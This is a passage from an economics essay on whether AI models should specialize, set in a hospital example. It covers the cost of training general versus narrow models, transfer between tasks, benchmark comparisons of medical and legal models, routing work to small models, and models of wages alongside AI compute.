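All this assumes that the skills are already in the weights. Suppose the hospital buys billing software that appeared after the model's training. Every copy that prepares a bill must first read the manual, so $T_h$ is no longer zero. A copy that prepares bills all day reads the manual once and uses it many times, so Rosen's reason for specializing applies again. The gain is small if the manual is short. It could be large if the work takes months to learn and the manual omits most of what a worker needs to know, but the gain would then depend largely on whether copies can keep and share what they learn on the job.

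A copy must also be able to use all the skills the job needs. Becker and Murphy's assumption that every task is necessary makes this condition strict. Suppose the copy that produces 7.5 working alone is only a tenth as good at one-twentieth of the tasks. To do all the tasks in the required proportions, it has to spend about a third of its time on the ones it does badly, and its output falls to about 5.2. If it can't do those tasks at all, it can't finish the job alone. The hospital's copies can't perform surgery, so they need the surgeon, and working with her brings back coordination costs. This division of labor helps because the surgeon can do something the model can't, so it gives no reason to divide up the tasks that every copy does well.

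Finally, the developer now bears Rosen's fixed cost of creating each skill and recovers it from the work of all the copies together. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* projects that training runs will need gigawatts of electricity, close to the average demand of large cities, and says the investment could be justified if AI can automate significant tasks across the economy. It also warns that enough training data may be hard to find, although it expects developers to find it.

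When a skill is rarely needed, training a person can make more financial sense than training a model. Suppose a person gives up $100,000 worth of time to learn a skill, adding it to a model costs $5 million, and each hour of using it is worth $50 after running costs. The person needs 2,000 hours of work, or about a year, to recover the cost, and the developer needs 100,000 hours. If the skill is reading scans, a thousand copies could reach that total in 100 hours each. But if the skill is repairing one type of medieval clock, and the world needs only 500 hours of it a year, the developer would need 200 years to recover the cost, while one human repairer could do so in four.

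## Is it better to train one general model or many narrow ones?

Copying removes the cost of teaching each worker, but a developer still pays for each model. The hospital could use one model for each profession or a single model trained in all three. Which option costs less to develop depends mainly on how much training the professions share.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, gives a hypothetical example in which training a model from scratch for any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion. A developer can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. The two approaches cost the same for one task, but for a hundred tasks, separate models cost $100 trillion, while the general model and its adaptations cost about $1.1 trillion.

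The example assumes that 99.9% of the cost of a narrow model goes on things that every other task needs too. Write $s$ for the cost of one narrow model, $G$ for the cost of the general model, $a$ for the cost of one adaptation and $N$ for the number of tasks. If $s$ is greater than $a$, the general model is cheaper when

$$G + Na < Ns, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad N > \frac{G}{s-a}.$$

If narrow models cost $10 billion each and nothing else changes, the general model is cheaper only when there are more than 111 tasks. If a narrow model costs less than the $1 billion adaptation, the general model is never cheaper. Barnett thinks separate training may have made sense when training budgets were tiny, as most were in 2018. His example also assumes that the adapted model does each job as well as a purpose-built one, and it leaves out running costs, which may favor a small model.

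Barnett was more interested in timing. With separate models, companies would automate the cheapest tasks first and the rest over many years. With a general model they could automate almost nothing until it was finished, and then a great deal at once. (He adds that general models improve by degrees, so the change needn't be that sudden.)

### How tasks help and hinder each other

The low adaptation cost Barnett describes depends on transfer, where training on one task improves performance on another. A model that has learned German from novels and newspapers doesn't have to learn the language again before it studies German law.

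Training on a narrow subject may also improve a model's performance on general ones. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) reports on two general models given further training in German law. With one method of producing the training questions, Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) gained two to three points on general tests of science reasoning. Its score on a broad knowledge test went from 71.6 to 71.0, which is within measurement noise. The other model, LLaMA 3.1, changed by less than two points on every test. These gains are small, but the legal training at least didn't make the models lose what they already knew.

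There is also a statistical argument for pooling data, called Stein's paradox, which *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* discusses even though it favors specialization overall. Suppose the hospital wants to estimate three unrelated quantities and has one noisy measurement of each, with an error variance of 1. If it takes each measurement as its estimate, the expected squared errors add up to 3. Stein found that some other rules have a lower expected total, whatever the true values are. For $p$ quantities, where $p$ is at least 3, one such rule is

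$$\hat{\theta}_i = \left(1 - \frac{p-2}{x_1^2 + \dots + x_p^2}\right) x_i.$$

With measurements of 2, 1 and 2, the squares add up to 9, so the rule multiplies each measurement by 8/9 and gives estimates of about 1.78, 0.89 and 1.78. Each estimate therefore depends on the measurements of two unrelated quantities.

The gain can be very small. If all three true values are zero, the expected total error falls from 3 to 2, but it gets closer to 3 the further the values are from zero. The guarantee also covers only the total, so one estimate can get worse while the others improve. Pooling radiology with accounting, for example, might improve only the accounting. So the paradox shows that pooling can help even when tasks are unrelated, but a large benefit probably requires tasks that have something in common. Recommender systems, for example, learn what one user likes partly from similar users.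 *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* objects that the argument ignores the cost of computing and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from.

Training on several tasks can also do harm, which researchers call negative transfer. Take a model with a single weight $w$, and suppose that it reads scans perfectly when $w = 1$ and does accounts perfectly when $w = -1$, with errors that grow as the square of the distance. Training on both tasks minimizes

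$$(w-1)^2 + (w+1)^2,$$

which gives $w = 0$ and an error of 1 on each task. Two narrow models would make no errors. But one model with a second weight, used only for accounts, would make none either. Negative transfer therefore depends on how much room the model has and on whether it can keep conflicting tasks apart.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on a set of 30 medical benchmarks and found what may be a real case of broader training making a model worse at a particular task. A version of the Qwen3 model that could also handle images did worse on medical text than a text-only version of the same size. The paper suggests that more careful training might prevent the loss.

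### The No Free Lunch theorem

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv make the broadest case for specialization in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that any system has limited resources, so one that concentrates them on a single task can usually gain more than one that spreads them over unrelated tasks. They think competition also pushes organisms and firms to specialize. In their view, even people aren't general. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever, plays far worse than the best computers, and people call him good only because they compare him with other people.

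They support this with the 1997 No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a system has to label two new scans as healthy or ill. There are four possible answers: both healthy, both ill, or one of each in either order. A system that calls both scans healthy gets two labels right in one case, one right in two cases, and none right in the last, for an average of one. Every other way of labeling them also averages one. If all four answers are equally likely whatever the scans look like, training cannot raise that average.

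In real scans the four answers aren't equally likely, because a tumor looks different from healthy tissue. That difference is why radiologists can learn to read scans. The theorem doesn't favor specialists either, because a model trained only on scans does no better than a general one when averaged over all possible problems. The scan model does better on real scans if what it has learned fits them, but a general model can learn the same things and learn about ledgers too.

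Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem mainly against definitions of general intelligence that cover anything computable. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. But their own goal covers only tasks that are useful to someone. The hospital has three professions to cover, and training in what they share helps with all of them. In Barnett's example, training costs $1.1 trillion in total, and each of the hundred tasks benefits from $1 trillion of it. So the theorem rules out a system that is good at every conceivable task, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to train one model or three.

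Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, made the related objection that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They replied that even a brain that could in principle learn anything computable can handle only a small fraction of possible problems with limited time and memory. That is true, but that fraction may include every problem the hospital needs to solve.

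Negative transfer is the stronger part of their case because it can affect even a handful of useful tasks. But they concede that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share an underlying structure, and that a general system could match a specialist at protein folding if it specialized internally. Finding out whether tasks like reading scans and doing accounts help or hinder each other therefore requires measurement.

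### Adapted models compared with general ones

Comparing an adapted model with the model it started from shows what the adaptation added, but a hospital choosing between the adapted model and the best general model available learns more from comparing those two. The two comparisons often give different answers, as Warner and colleagues' results show. They score each model by its weighted average win rate against other models, from 0 to 1.

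| Type of medical test | Adapted model | Model it started from | Best general model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | MedGemma 4B: 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B: 0.321 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 0.663 |
| Checkable answers | MedGemma 27B: 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B: 0.461 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 0.663 |
| Checkable answers | Baichuan-M3: 0.598 | Qwen3 235B Thinking: 0.603 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 0.663 |
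| Open-ended answers | Baichuan-M3: 0.568 | Qwen3 235B Thinking: 0.516 | GPT-5.2: 0.639 |

Medical training usually improved a model, but not enough to beat the best general models. The gain also varied with the test. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compared biomedical models with their general counterparts on questions about the quality of medical research papers, and only one pair differed significantly.

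In *LiveMedBench* (2026), which covers 38 models, the general model GPT-5.2 scored highest at 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical models. But *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that such results don't show that medical training is ineffective, because the models also differ in age, size and overall ability. This seems right, and a fair test would give the same medical training to a leading general model. Warner and colleagues expect this to bring further gains.

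The results in law are similar. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two older legal models average 0.373 and 0.448 on a legal benchmark, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a general model, averages 0.747. On the part of the benchmark that tests knowledge of the law, a newly trained legal model scores 0.689 to Gemini's 0.644. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a German tax-law model with 28 billion weights does better on university examinations than several much larger general models, but DeepSeek-R1, a general model with 671 billion weights, does best. The legal model in *LegalOne* (2026) has 8 billion weights and performs about as well as much larger general models, though one of the largest, Kimi K2, comes first. Adapting a model to law can apparently make up for much of a difference in size, but not yet all of it.

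Comparisons between finished products are harder to interpret. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two AI tools made for doctors. In the version later published in *Nature Medicine*, Gemini scored 97.4% on medical licensing questions and OpenEvidence scored 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians. One referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) thought the design had fundamental flaws, though the main observation might be right in direction.

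Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote each one. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

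OpenEvidence ran the survey for this study, and its own users had asked the 620 main questions. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom only 1.2% completed the survey. The choice of questions can't fully explain the preference for OpenEvidence, because physicians also preferred it on a sample of HealthBench questions, by a smaller margin of 14.1 points. The two studies tested different versions of the models and graded the answers differently, and either difference could explain some of the disagreement.

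Neither study settles whether a narrowly trained model is better. OpenEvidence's largest lead was in the quality of its sources (+38.8), which could come from a good search system rather than from medical training. Feng and colleagues credit "targeted engineering and customization", and a company could do much of that around a general model. These results are more useful to a doctor choosing a product than to a developer deciding what to train. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, also points out that little independent evidence exists on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

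### Unusual data

Narrow training is more likely to beat general training when a task depends on data that general models rarely see. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its developers designed the network and its training for that one task, and it became far more accurate than earlier methods. But nobody trained a general model on the same data with the same care, so we don't know whether adding other subjects would have made AlphaFold worse. English prose probably wouldn't help much with predicting protein structures, so including it would raise the cost of training for little benefit.

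The hospital's scans are a less extreme case. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma had its greatest advantage for its size on medical images, where it did better than much larger general models. It lost only a little general ability compared with Gemma models of the same size.

Some unusual data exist in only one place. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion weights that learned to sort patients' requests from one hospital's own records. It did better than two models with about 7 billion weights, one general and one medical, because the job depended more on that hospital's administrative rules than on medicine. The paper acknowledges that the comparison was uneven, since the larger models hadn't seen the records. The result supports training on local data, but a hospital could also use those data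 to adapt a general model.

### Branches, and experts inside one model

Developers keep specialized branches of general models, at least in medicine, but they tend to rebuild them as the general models improve. Google made MedGemma from Gemma 3 and later released version 1.5 of the smallest MedGemma model. The Chinese company Baichuan built its M2 medical model on Qwen 2.5, then moved to the much larger Qwen3 for M3. A newer general model of about the same size as M2 had already scored slightly higher than it on tests with checkable answers, although M2 was still better on open-ended ones. Warner and colleagues left most other medical models out of their tests because they were built on outdated general ones. The models that led those tests, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, are general models with medical skill built in. The specialized branches still depend on someone training a good general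 model first.

A general model can also specialize internally. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks called experts, and a component called the router gives each expert a score for every token. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token. If $x$ is the token's internal representation, $E_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ the importance the router gives it, the layer's output is

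$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $S$ is the small set of experts that the router has chosen. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion weights but, as Warner and colleagues note, uses about 5 billion for each token, or roughly 4%.

This resembles the second weight in the scans-and-accounts example, since conflicting tasks can use different weights within one model. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because nobody assigns one expert to read scans and another to do accounts. The router and the experts learn together in training, and the router can choose different experts from one word to the next.

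Goldfeder and colleagues take mixture-of-experts models as evidence that sharing one set of weights across every input doesn't work best. That is a reasonable reading, but the design weakens the case for separate models. The experts are trained together in a single run, and every copy of the model contains all of them, so a copy that reads scans can also do accounting.

### Competition between developers

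Even if one general model is cheaper than many narrow ones, different companies might train models with different strengths. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyzes a theoretical competition in which developers divide their investment among skills such as coding and mathematics. Each developer tries to maximize its number of wins in comparisons with rivals, minus the cost of its investment.

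If all the developers are equally good at turning investment into each skill, there is an equilibrium in which they all make the same choices, so their models have the same strengths. They may specialize if each finds a different skill easier to improve. In one example, two developers are each four times as productive in one skill as in the other, and each invests one unit, all in its stronger skill. A small further investment in that skill would raise a developer's average win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals its cost. Investing in the weaker skill would add only 1/36 per unit, so neither developer wants to change. But developers with different abilities can still build similar models. In another example, two developers with very different production methods end up with almost identical profiles because both face the same scoring weights.

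Raman and colleagues then looked at ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 on LM Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, they found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed consistently above or below the predicted rating. Anthropic, for instance, was persistently weaker in English than its overall strength suggested, and Cohere was stronger in creative writing. Developers also tended to fix their weaknesses. Being 10 points further behind the leader was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the best model and the tenth-best fell by 53%.

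These are correlations, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, and differences in ratings may not matter much to users. The ratings also don't show developers limiting themselves to separate specialties, since Anthropic's models still write English and Cohere's still answer questions about code. A developer can copy its own model as often as it likes, but it can't normally copy a rival's private data or the experience of a rival's engineers. Lasting differences in data and experience could keep general models somewhat different even if no developer wanted to train a narrow one.

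## Who should do what when computing power is the scarce input?

After a developer trains its models, someone must decide which model does each job. For people, economists usually answer with comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used in the early nineteenth century to explain why countries trade. A person who spends an hour on one task can't spend it on another, and the work they give up is the opportunity cost. Under comparative advantage, each task goes to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else would do it faster.

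Suppose the hospital employs Ana and Ben for eight hours a day each. (The figures for them, and for the two models further on, are invented to show the reasoning. They don't come from a study.)

| | Scans per hour | Bills per hour | Opportunity cost of one scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 12 | 2 bills |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | 6 bills |

Ana is faster at both tasks. If she and Ben each spend half the day on scans and half on bills, they read 28 scans and prepare 72 bills. If Ben spends the whole day on bills, he prepares 48. Ana then prepares the other 24 in two hours and reads 36 scans in the remaining six. The hospital gets eight more scans read and the same number of bills, although neither of them has learned anything or worked any longer.

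### Why identical copies gain nothing by trading

Now replace Ana and Ben with two copies of a model that works at Ana's speed. A scan costs either copy two bills, so if one copy takes over a scan and hands back two bills, the total stays the same. The hospital gets 48 scans and 96 bills a day whether each copy does half of each task or one copy does all the scans. If any number of copies work $H$ hours between them and spend $h$ of those hours on scans,

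$$\text{scans} = 6h, \qquad \text{bills} = 12(H-h),$$

and it makes no difference which copies supplied the $h$ hours.

Faster hardware doesn't change this. A copy on chips that are twice as fast reads 12 scans or prepares 24 bills an hour, so it could still prepare two bills in the time it takes to read one scan.

Copies with the same weights can gain by trading if they differ in some other way. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical examples of a robot that pays another robot to do a job near the second robot's location, and of two personal assistants that try to book the same room for their users, where one gives way and the other compensates it. The agents in each pair could run on the same weights. In the hospital, a copy that has just read a patient's file can answer a question about it with less compute than one that hasn't. Differences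 in location, information and ownership can therefore make trade worthwhile, but they give a developer no reason to train the copies differently.

### Large and small models

A large model and a small one do have different opportunity costs, so it may seem that comparative advantage should decide between them. But the hospital has a fixed number of Ben's hours to use up, and it doesn't have a fixed number of small-model hours. Both models run on compute, which it can move from one to the other. Suppose they need these amounts of compute to finish a task, counting failed attempts:

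| | Units of compute per scan | Units of compute per bill |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2 | 3 |
| Small model | 20 | 4 |

The large model needs less compute for both tasks. The small model uses less for each word it writes, but it has to start again so often that it uses more overall. Comparative advantage would still assign the bills to the small model, because one bill takes it only as much compute as a fifth of a scan, while one bill takes the large model as much as one and a half scans.

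Suppose the hospital has 1,200 units of compute a day. If half of it could run only the small model, the small model would prepare 150 bills and the large one would read 300 scans. If the hospital can use any of its compute for either model, the large model can prepare the same 150 bills with 450 units and read 375 scans with the remaining 750. The hospital therefore does best by running only the large model.

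Now suppose a better small model needs only 1 unit for a bill. It prepares the 150 bills with 150 units, which leaves 1,050 for the large model to read 525 scans. The small model gets the bills this time because it needs less compute for them than the large one does. Let $a_{im}$ be the compute that model $m$ needs to finish task $i$ to an acceptable standard. For each task, the hospital should pick the model with the lowest absolute compute use, $a_{im}$, and it never has to compare one task with another.

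Comparative advantage matters for Ana and Ben because the hospital can't turn Ben's hours into Ana's. If it could, it would get 60 scans instead of 36, along with the same 72 bills. Comparative advantage also matters for compute that can't move. If the chip in a phone can run only a small model, the phone may as well do whatever that model is least bad at, even when a model in a data center would use less compute. But a company buying or renting chips can choose what to run on them.

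### Babbage's principle

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating machines, gave a reason for dividing labor that Smith's list leaves out. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, he argued that dividing a job lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each part needs. Suppose a case takes one hour of diagnosis and three of paperwork, and a doctor earns $100 an hour and a clerk $25. The case costs $400 if the doctor does everything and $175 if the clerk does the paperwork, even if the clerk is no faster than the doctor.

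A doctor's time is expensive because few people have her training. Copies of a model all cost the same to run, so a hospital pays nothing extra when a copy that can diagnose patients does paperwork instead. But a large model uses more compute than a small one, so giving it work that a small one could do can be wasteful.

Companies can act on this in three main ways. They can use a small model for the easier parts of a job. They can improve its performance on those parts through distillation, which means training it to imitate a large model's answers. They can also use routing, in which a program or another model sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it.

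Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from the chip maker Nvidia, argue for doing all three. They count a model as small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant under roughly 10 billion weights. An AI agent calls its model many times, and they argue that most of these calls are for narrow, repetitive jobs, such as working out what a user wants or filling in the inputs to a tool. They estimate that serving a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

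They estimate that specialized small models could reliably handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with agents as managers and engineers. For Open Operator, which automates office workflows, the estimate is 40%, and for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen, it is 70%. If a share $f$ of calls moves to a model that is $k$ times cheaper, the saving is

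$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right).$$

That gives 36% if $f$ is 40% and $k$ is 10, and 68% if $f$ is 70% and $k$ is 30.

These savings are probably too high. Belcak and colleagues judged what each kind of call demands, but they don't report running the three agents on small models to see how much worse they performed. They also expect that large models will still plan, debug and handle surprises. Those calls are probably longer, so the 60% of calls that small models could take may account for much less than 60% of the cost.

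The evidence is mixed on whether small models can match the quality of large ones. Belcak and colleagues cite an 8-billion-weight Salesforce model that used tools better than GPT-4o, and a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that also outperformed GPT-4o. Some of their other comparisons are with older large models, but a hospital would compare a small model with the best large one available now. In the medical tests by Warner and colleagues, the smaller MedGemma did much worse than the larger one. But the tiny model trained on one hospital's own records sorted patients' requests better than far larger models. How much quality a small model loses seems to depend mostly on how much the task requires beyond the examples the model was trained on.

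Belcak and colleagues suggest a way to move an existing agent to small models. The company records the agent's calls to the large model, removes private data, groups similar calls, and picks a small model for each group. It then trains each small model on the recorded examples, sometimes using the large model's answers as the target. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. Later, the company retrains the small models and the router on new data.

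Routing also has costs of its own. Suppose the hospital lets a small model try every job first and passes the failures on to a large one. If an attempt costs $c_S$ on the small model and $c_L$ on the large one, checking the result costs $v$, and the small model succeeds in a share $p$ of jobs, the average cost is

$$c_S + v + (1-p)\,c_L.$$

In an illustrative case, the large model costs 10 cents a job, the small one costs half a cent, checking costs 1 cent, and the small model succeeds 60% of the time. Trying the small model first then lowers the average cost of a job from 10 cents to 5.5. But if the check misses one extra error in every hundred jobs, and each costs the hospital $5 to fix, that adds 5 cents a job and wipes out the saving. Small models are therefore most useful where mistakes are cheap to fix or easy to spot.

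Another objection is that a specialized model is hard to keep busy. Belcak and colleagues accept this and say the answer varies from case to case, though they expect better scheduling software to help. John Rae saw the same problem with idle tools. If a small model is 20 times cheaper when its chips are fully used, but its chips are in use only 5% of the time, it costs as much per job as a large model that is always busy.

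So Babbage's principle applies to AI, and it is the best economic reason so far for a company to run more than one model. But it divides work by difficulty, which may not match how professions divide it. A small general model could read the easy scans and prepare the easy bills, while a large model handles the hard scans and bills. Narrow training helps when the small model isn't good enough without it, because a model with few weights has less room for skills it won't use.

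### What people earn alongside compute

The hospital can start another copy within seconds, but it can't get another radiologist that way. With people in fixed supply, wages adjust until someone wants to employ them. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, give an example with 100 tasks. A person's productivity is 100 on every task, while an AI copy's is 200 on half of them and 10 on the rest. If a person costs $w$ and a copy costs $r$, one unit of the tasks AI is good at costs $w/100$ from a person and $r/200$ from a copy. One unit of the other tasks costs $w/100$ or $r/10$. The cheapest arrangement gives AI the first group and people the second whenever

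$$\frac{r}{2} < w < 10r.$$

If the wage were above $10r$, copies would be cheaper at everything and nobody would hire people, so people looking for work would have to accept less. Comparative advantage keeps people employed in this way, but it doesn't guarantee them a good wage.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out where wages end up if AI can eventually do every kind of work and the supply of compute keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. He counts producing energy and advancing science as bottleneck work, and crafts and hospitality as supplementary.

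In Restrepo's economy, compute ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps with people working alongside it. AI and people couldn't divide the bottlenecks between them for long, because the number of people is fixed. The work that only people did would stay the same size while everything else grew, and it would hold the rest back. This is consistent with Ricardo, whose example with two countries and two goods requires only one of the countries to specialize completely. AI is in the position of Ana, who did both tasks while Ben did only bills, and because AI is so large it also sets the prices.

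People then do whatever saves the most compute. If $\alpha(\omega)$ is the compute needed to replace an hour of a person's work on task $\omega$, and each unit of compute adds $A$ to output, the wage for bottleneck work settles at

$$W = A \times \max_{\omega} \alpha(\omega).$$

Suppose an hour of a radiologist's time frees up 10 units of compute if she reads scans and 3 if she prepares bills, and each unit produces $4 of output. She reads scans and earns $40 an hour, the value of the compute she frees up. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than the cost of the compute that could replace it, since otherwise someone would automate it.

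Wages stay positive in this economy, but they stop growing with output, and labor's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo estimates people's total computing power by multiplying billions of people by the $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second that a brain might perform, which gives at most about $10^{28}$. He cites an estimate that the economy could eventually have $10^{54}$. All of today's computers together perform about $10^{21}$ operations a second, so people still have most of the computing power and the change he describes is still far off.

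Restrepo concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could raise output by producing things the old way, which is impossible if the economy was already using everyone efficiently. The argument covers total wages, so some people could still lose a lot. It also assumes that skill and compute are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that if the group needs land and energy that AI firms also want, it may not be able to produce what it used to.

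Other economists are less hopeful about wages, or less sure that compute can do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages stay high while labor is scarce relative to capital, then fall sharply once the two can replace each other. Restrepo's model can produce a similar drop when software progress, rather than a shortage of compute, limits how fast work is automated. A worker whose last task becomes automatable then loses the whole scarcity premium. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people still have to check what AI produces. If AI output grows faster than the capacity to check it, some of that output may only look useful, and growth no longer follows compute. That seems a serious limit for the next few years, though it is weaker in Restrepo's long run, where AI can also do the checking if people trust it to.

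Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, reverse one of Restrepo's assumptions. In their model, compute is plentiful and human time limits firms that combine people and AI. Within a firm, less knowledgeable people try each problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver", much as a small model passes hard jobs to a large one. AI turns each unit of compute into an agent, and all the agents have the same knowledge. An agent that is stuck therefore gains nothing by asking another agent and needs help from a person who knows more.

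The effect on people depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as the people who did routine work, the best human solvers switch to helping AI agents. The remaining human workers have to rely on less knowledgeable solvers, and firms become smaller and less productive. The least knowledgeable people lose and the most knowledgeable gain. If the AI knows as much as the solvers did, it can help the least knowledgeable people cheaply. Both they and the most knowledgeable people then gain, while some former solvers have to return to routine work.

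Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice, either because of its limits or because regulators require it. Such AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it helps them without competing with them, but total output is lower than with AI that works on its own. Restricting what copies may do can therefore change who gains from them, even if the weights stay the same. Restrepo's model cannot produce this result because it leaves out firms and the time people spend helping one another.

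### Coders, writers and copies

Imas and colleagues combine these questions by asking which workers, human or AI, end up in a firm together and how large the firm becomes. Each worker has a score for coding, a score for writing and a score for coordination, meaning how well they work with others. Their example has 14 people:

| Role | Number of people | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
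| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence $L$ is the harmonic mean of its workers' average coding score $\bar{y}_1$ and average writing score $\bar{y}_2$:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}.$$

This kind of average stays low if either score is low, which is appropriate because a product with excellent code and unreadable instructions isn't much use. A coder working alone has a competence of $2/(1/9+1/1) = 1.8$, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is 5. Adding more coders to a firm of coders leaves its competence at 1.8. Imas and colleagues call the gain from combining different people "mosaic intelligence".

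Copies of one model can't gain in this way because the average of identical scores is the same score. If a model scores 3 for both skills, one copy has a competence of 3, and so does a firm of a thousand copies. That is higher than the competence of any of the 14 people alone but lower than that of a balanced human team, so a test that compares AI with individuals could give the wrong idea of which firms would win. Two models with different strengths could gain from mixing as people do. But a developer may be able to train one model to score 9 for both skills, which would beat the human team without mixing.

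The size of a firm depends on coordination. If a firm has $m$ workers whose average coordination is $\bar{y}_*$, each of them produces

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{\phi m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{\bar{y}_*} \times \frac{1}{1+m}, \qquad \phi = \frac{7}{4}.$$

The second factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The third is the benefit of building on colleagues' work, and the last is the cost of spreading attention over more colleagues. When $\bar{y}_*$ is below 1, output per worker is highest at

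$$m^* = \frac{\phi}{1-\bar{y}_*} - 1.$$

For coders and writers, the formula gives a best firm size of six workers. Competence doesn't appear in the formula, so better skills make each worker more productive but don't increase the best firm size.

Six coders in one firm produce 5.0 each, compared with 3.6 if they work alone. When the writers join, the twelve specialists form two balanced firms and produce 13.8 each. Coders' pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13 times the cost of running one AI copy, although they are no better at coding than before. Adding the two coordinators raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0. A coordinator would earn 0.70 alone but earns 2.41 in a firm, because she makes everyone around her more productive.

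Imas and colleagues then add AI copies and improve them in different directions. Firms can sell in a large market, where the price stays the same however much they sell, or in a small one, where the price falls as they sell more.

| AI in the model | AI firms | People |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the average person working alone, in competence and coordination | About seven copies each | All 14 have work, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30 |
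| Better than everyone at both tasks, with the same coordination as before | Still about seven copies each | Coordinators work with AI and earn 0.48, while specialists serve the small market and earn 0.39 |
| Coordination above 1, but no better than the best people at the tasks | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists keep their jobs in the small market, but some coordinators lose theirs |
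| Better than everyone at both tasks, and coordination above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists still work in the small market, but coordinators don't |

Pay falls in the first case even though balanced human teams are still far more competent than AI. Before AI, there were only twelve specialists, and they couldn't produce as much as buyers wanted, so part of their pay came from being scarce. Copies of the AI can expand supply until the price drops to the cost of running them, which removes that part of the specialists' pay.

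The threshold at 1 matters because of the last two factors in the output formula. Above 1, a copy gains more from its colleagues than it loses by giving them attention, so a larger firm always produces more per copy and the largest one can undercut the rest. If coordination improves further, the giant firm may shrink, since fewer copies can supply everything people want to buy. Imas and colleagues think current AI is well below the threshold, and cite experiments in which adding agents brings diminishing returns.

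Jobs can disappear gradually or all at once. In a version of their model where people won't work for less than a copy costs, Imas and colleagues hold AI coordination at 0.96 and raise both task scores from 3. A firm that employs both people and AI gradually cuts its specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a person) to none when the scores reach about 3.30. If they instead hold the scores at 4 and raise coordination from 0.80, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI firms become cheaper than human ones and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

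Imas and colleagues repeatedly point out that none of these numbers is a forecast. They chose the scores, the prices and the shape of the output formula to illustrate the mechanisms, and they admit that the formula is a little ad hoc. Giving the coordinators a score of 0.9 instead of 0.97, for example, would change their pay. The distinction between skill and coordination is more useful than the particular wages, because tests of AI usually measure only skill.

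The AI firms of about seven copies also depend on an assumption that may not hold. The model gives copies the same gain from dividing work as people, through $\phi$. In Becker and Murphy's theory that gain comes from having fewer tasks to learn, and copies don't have to learn them. Setting $\phi$ to zero for copies leaves

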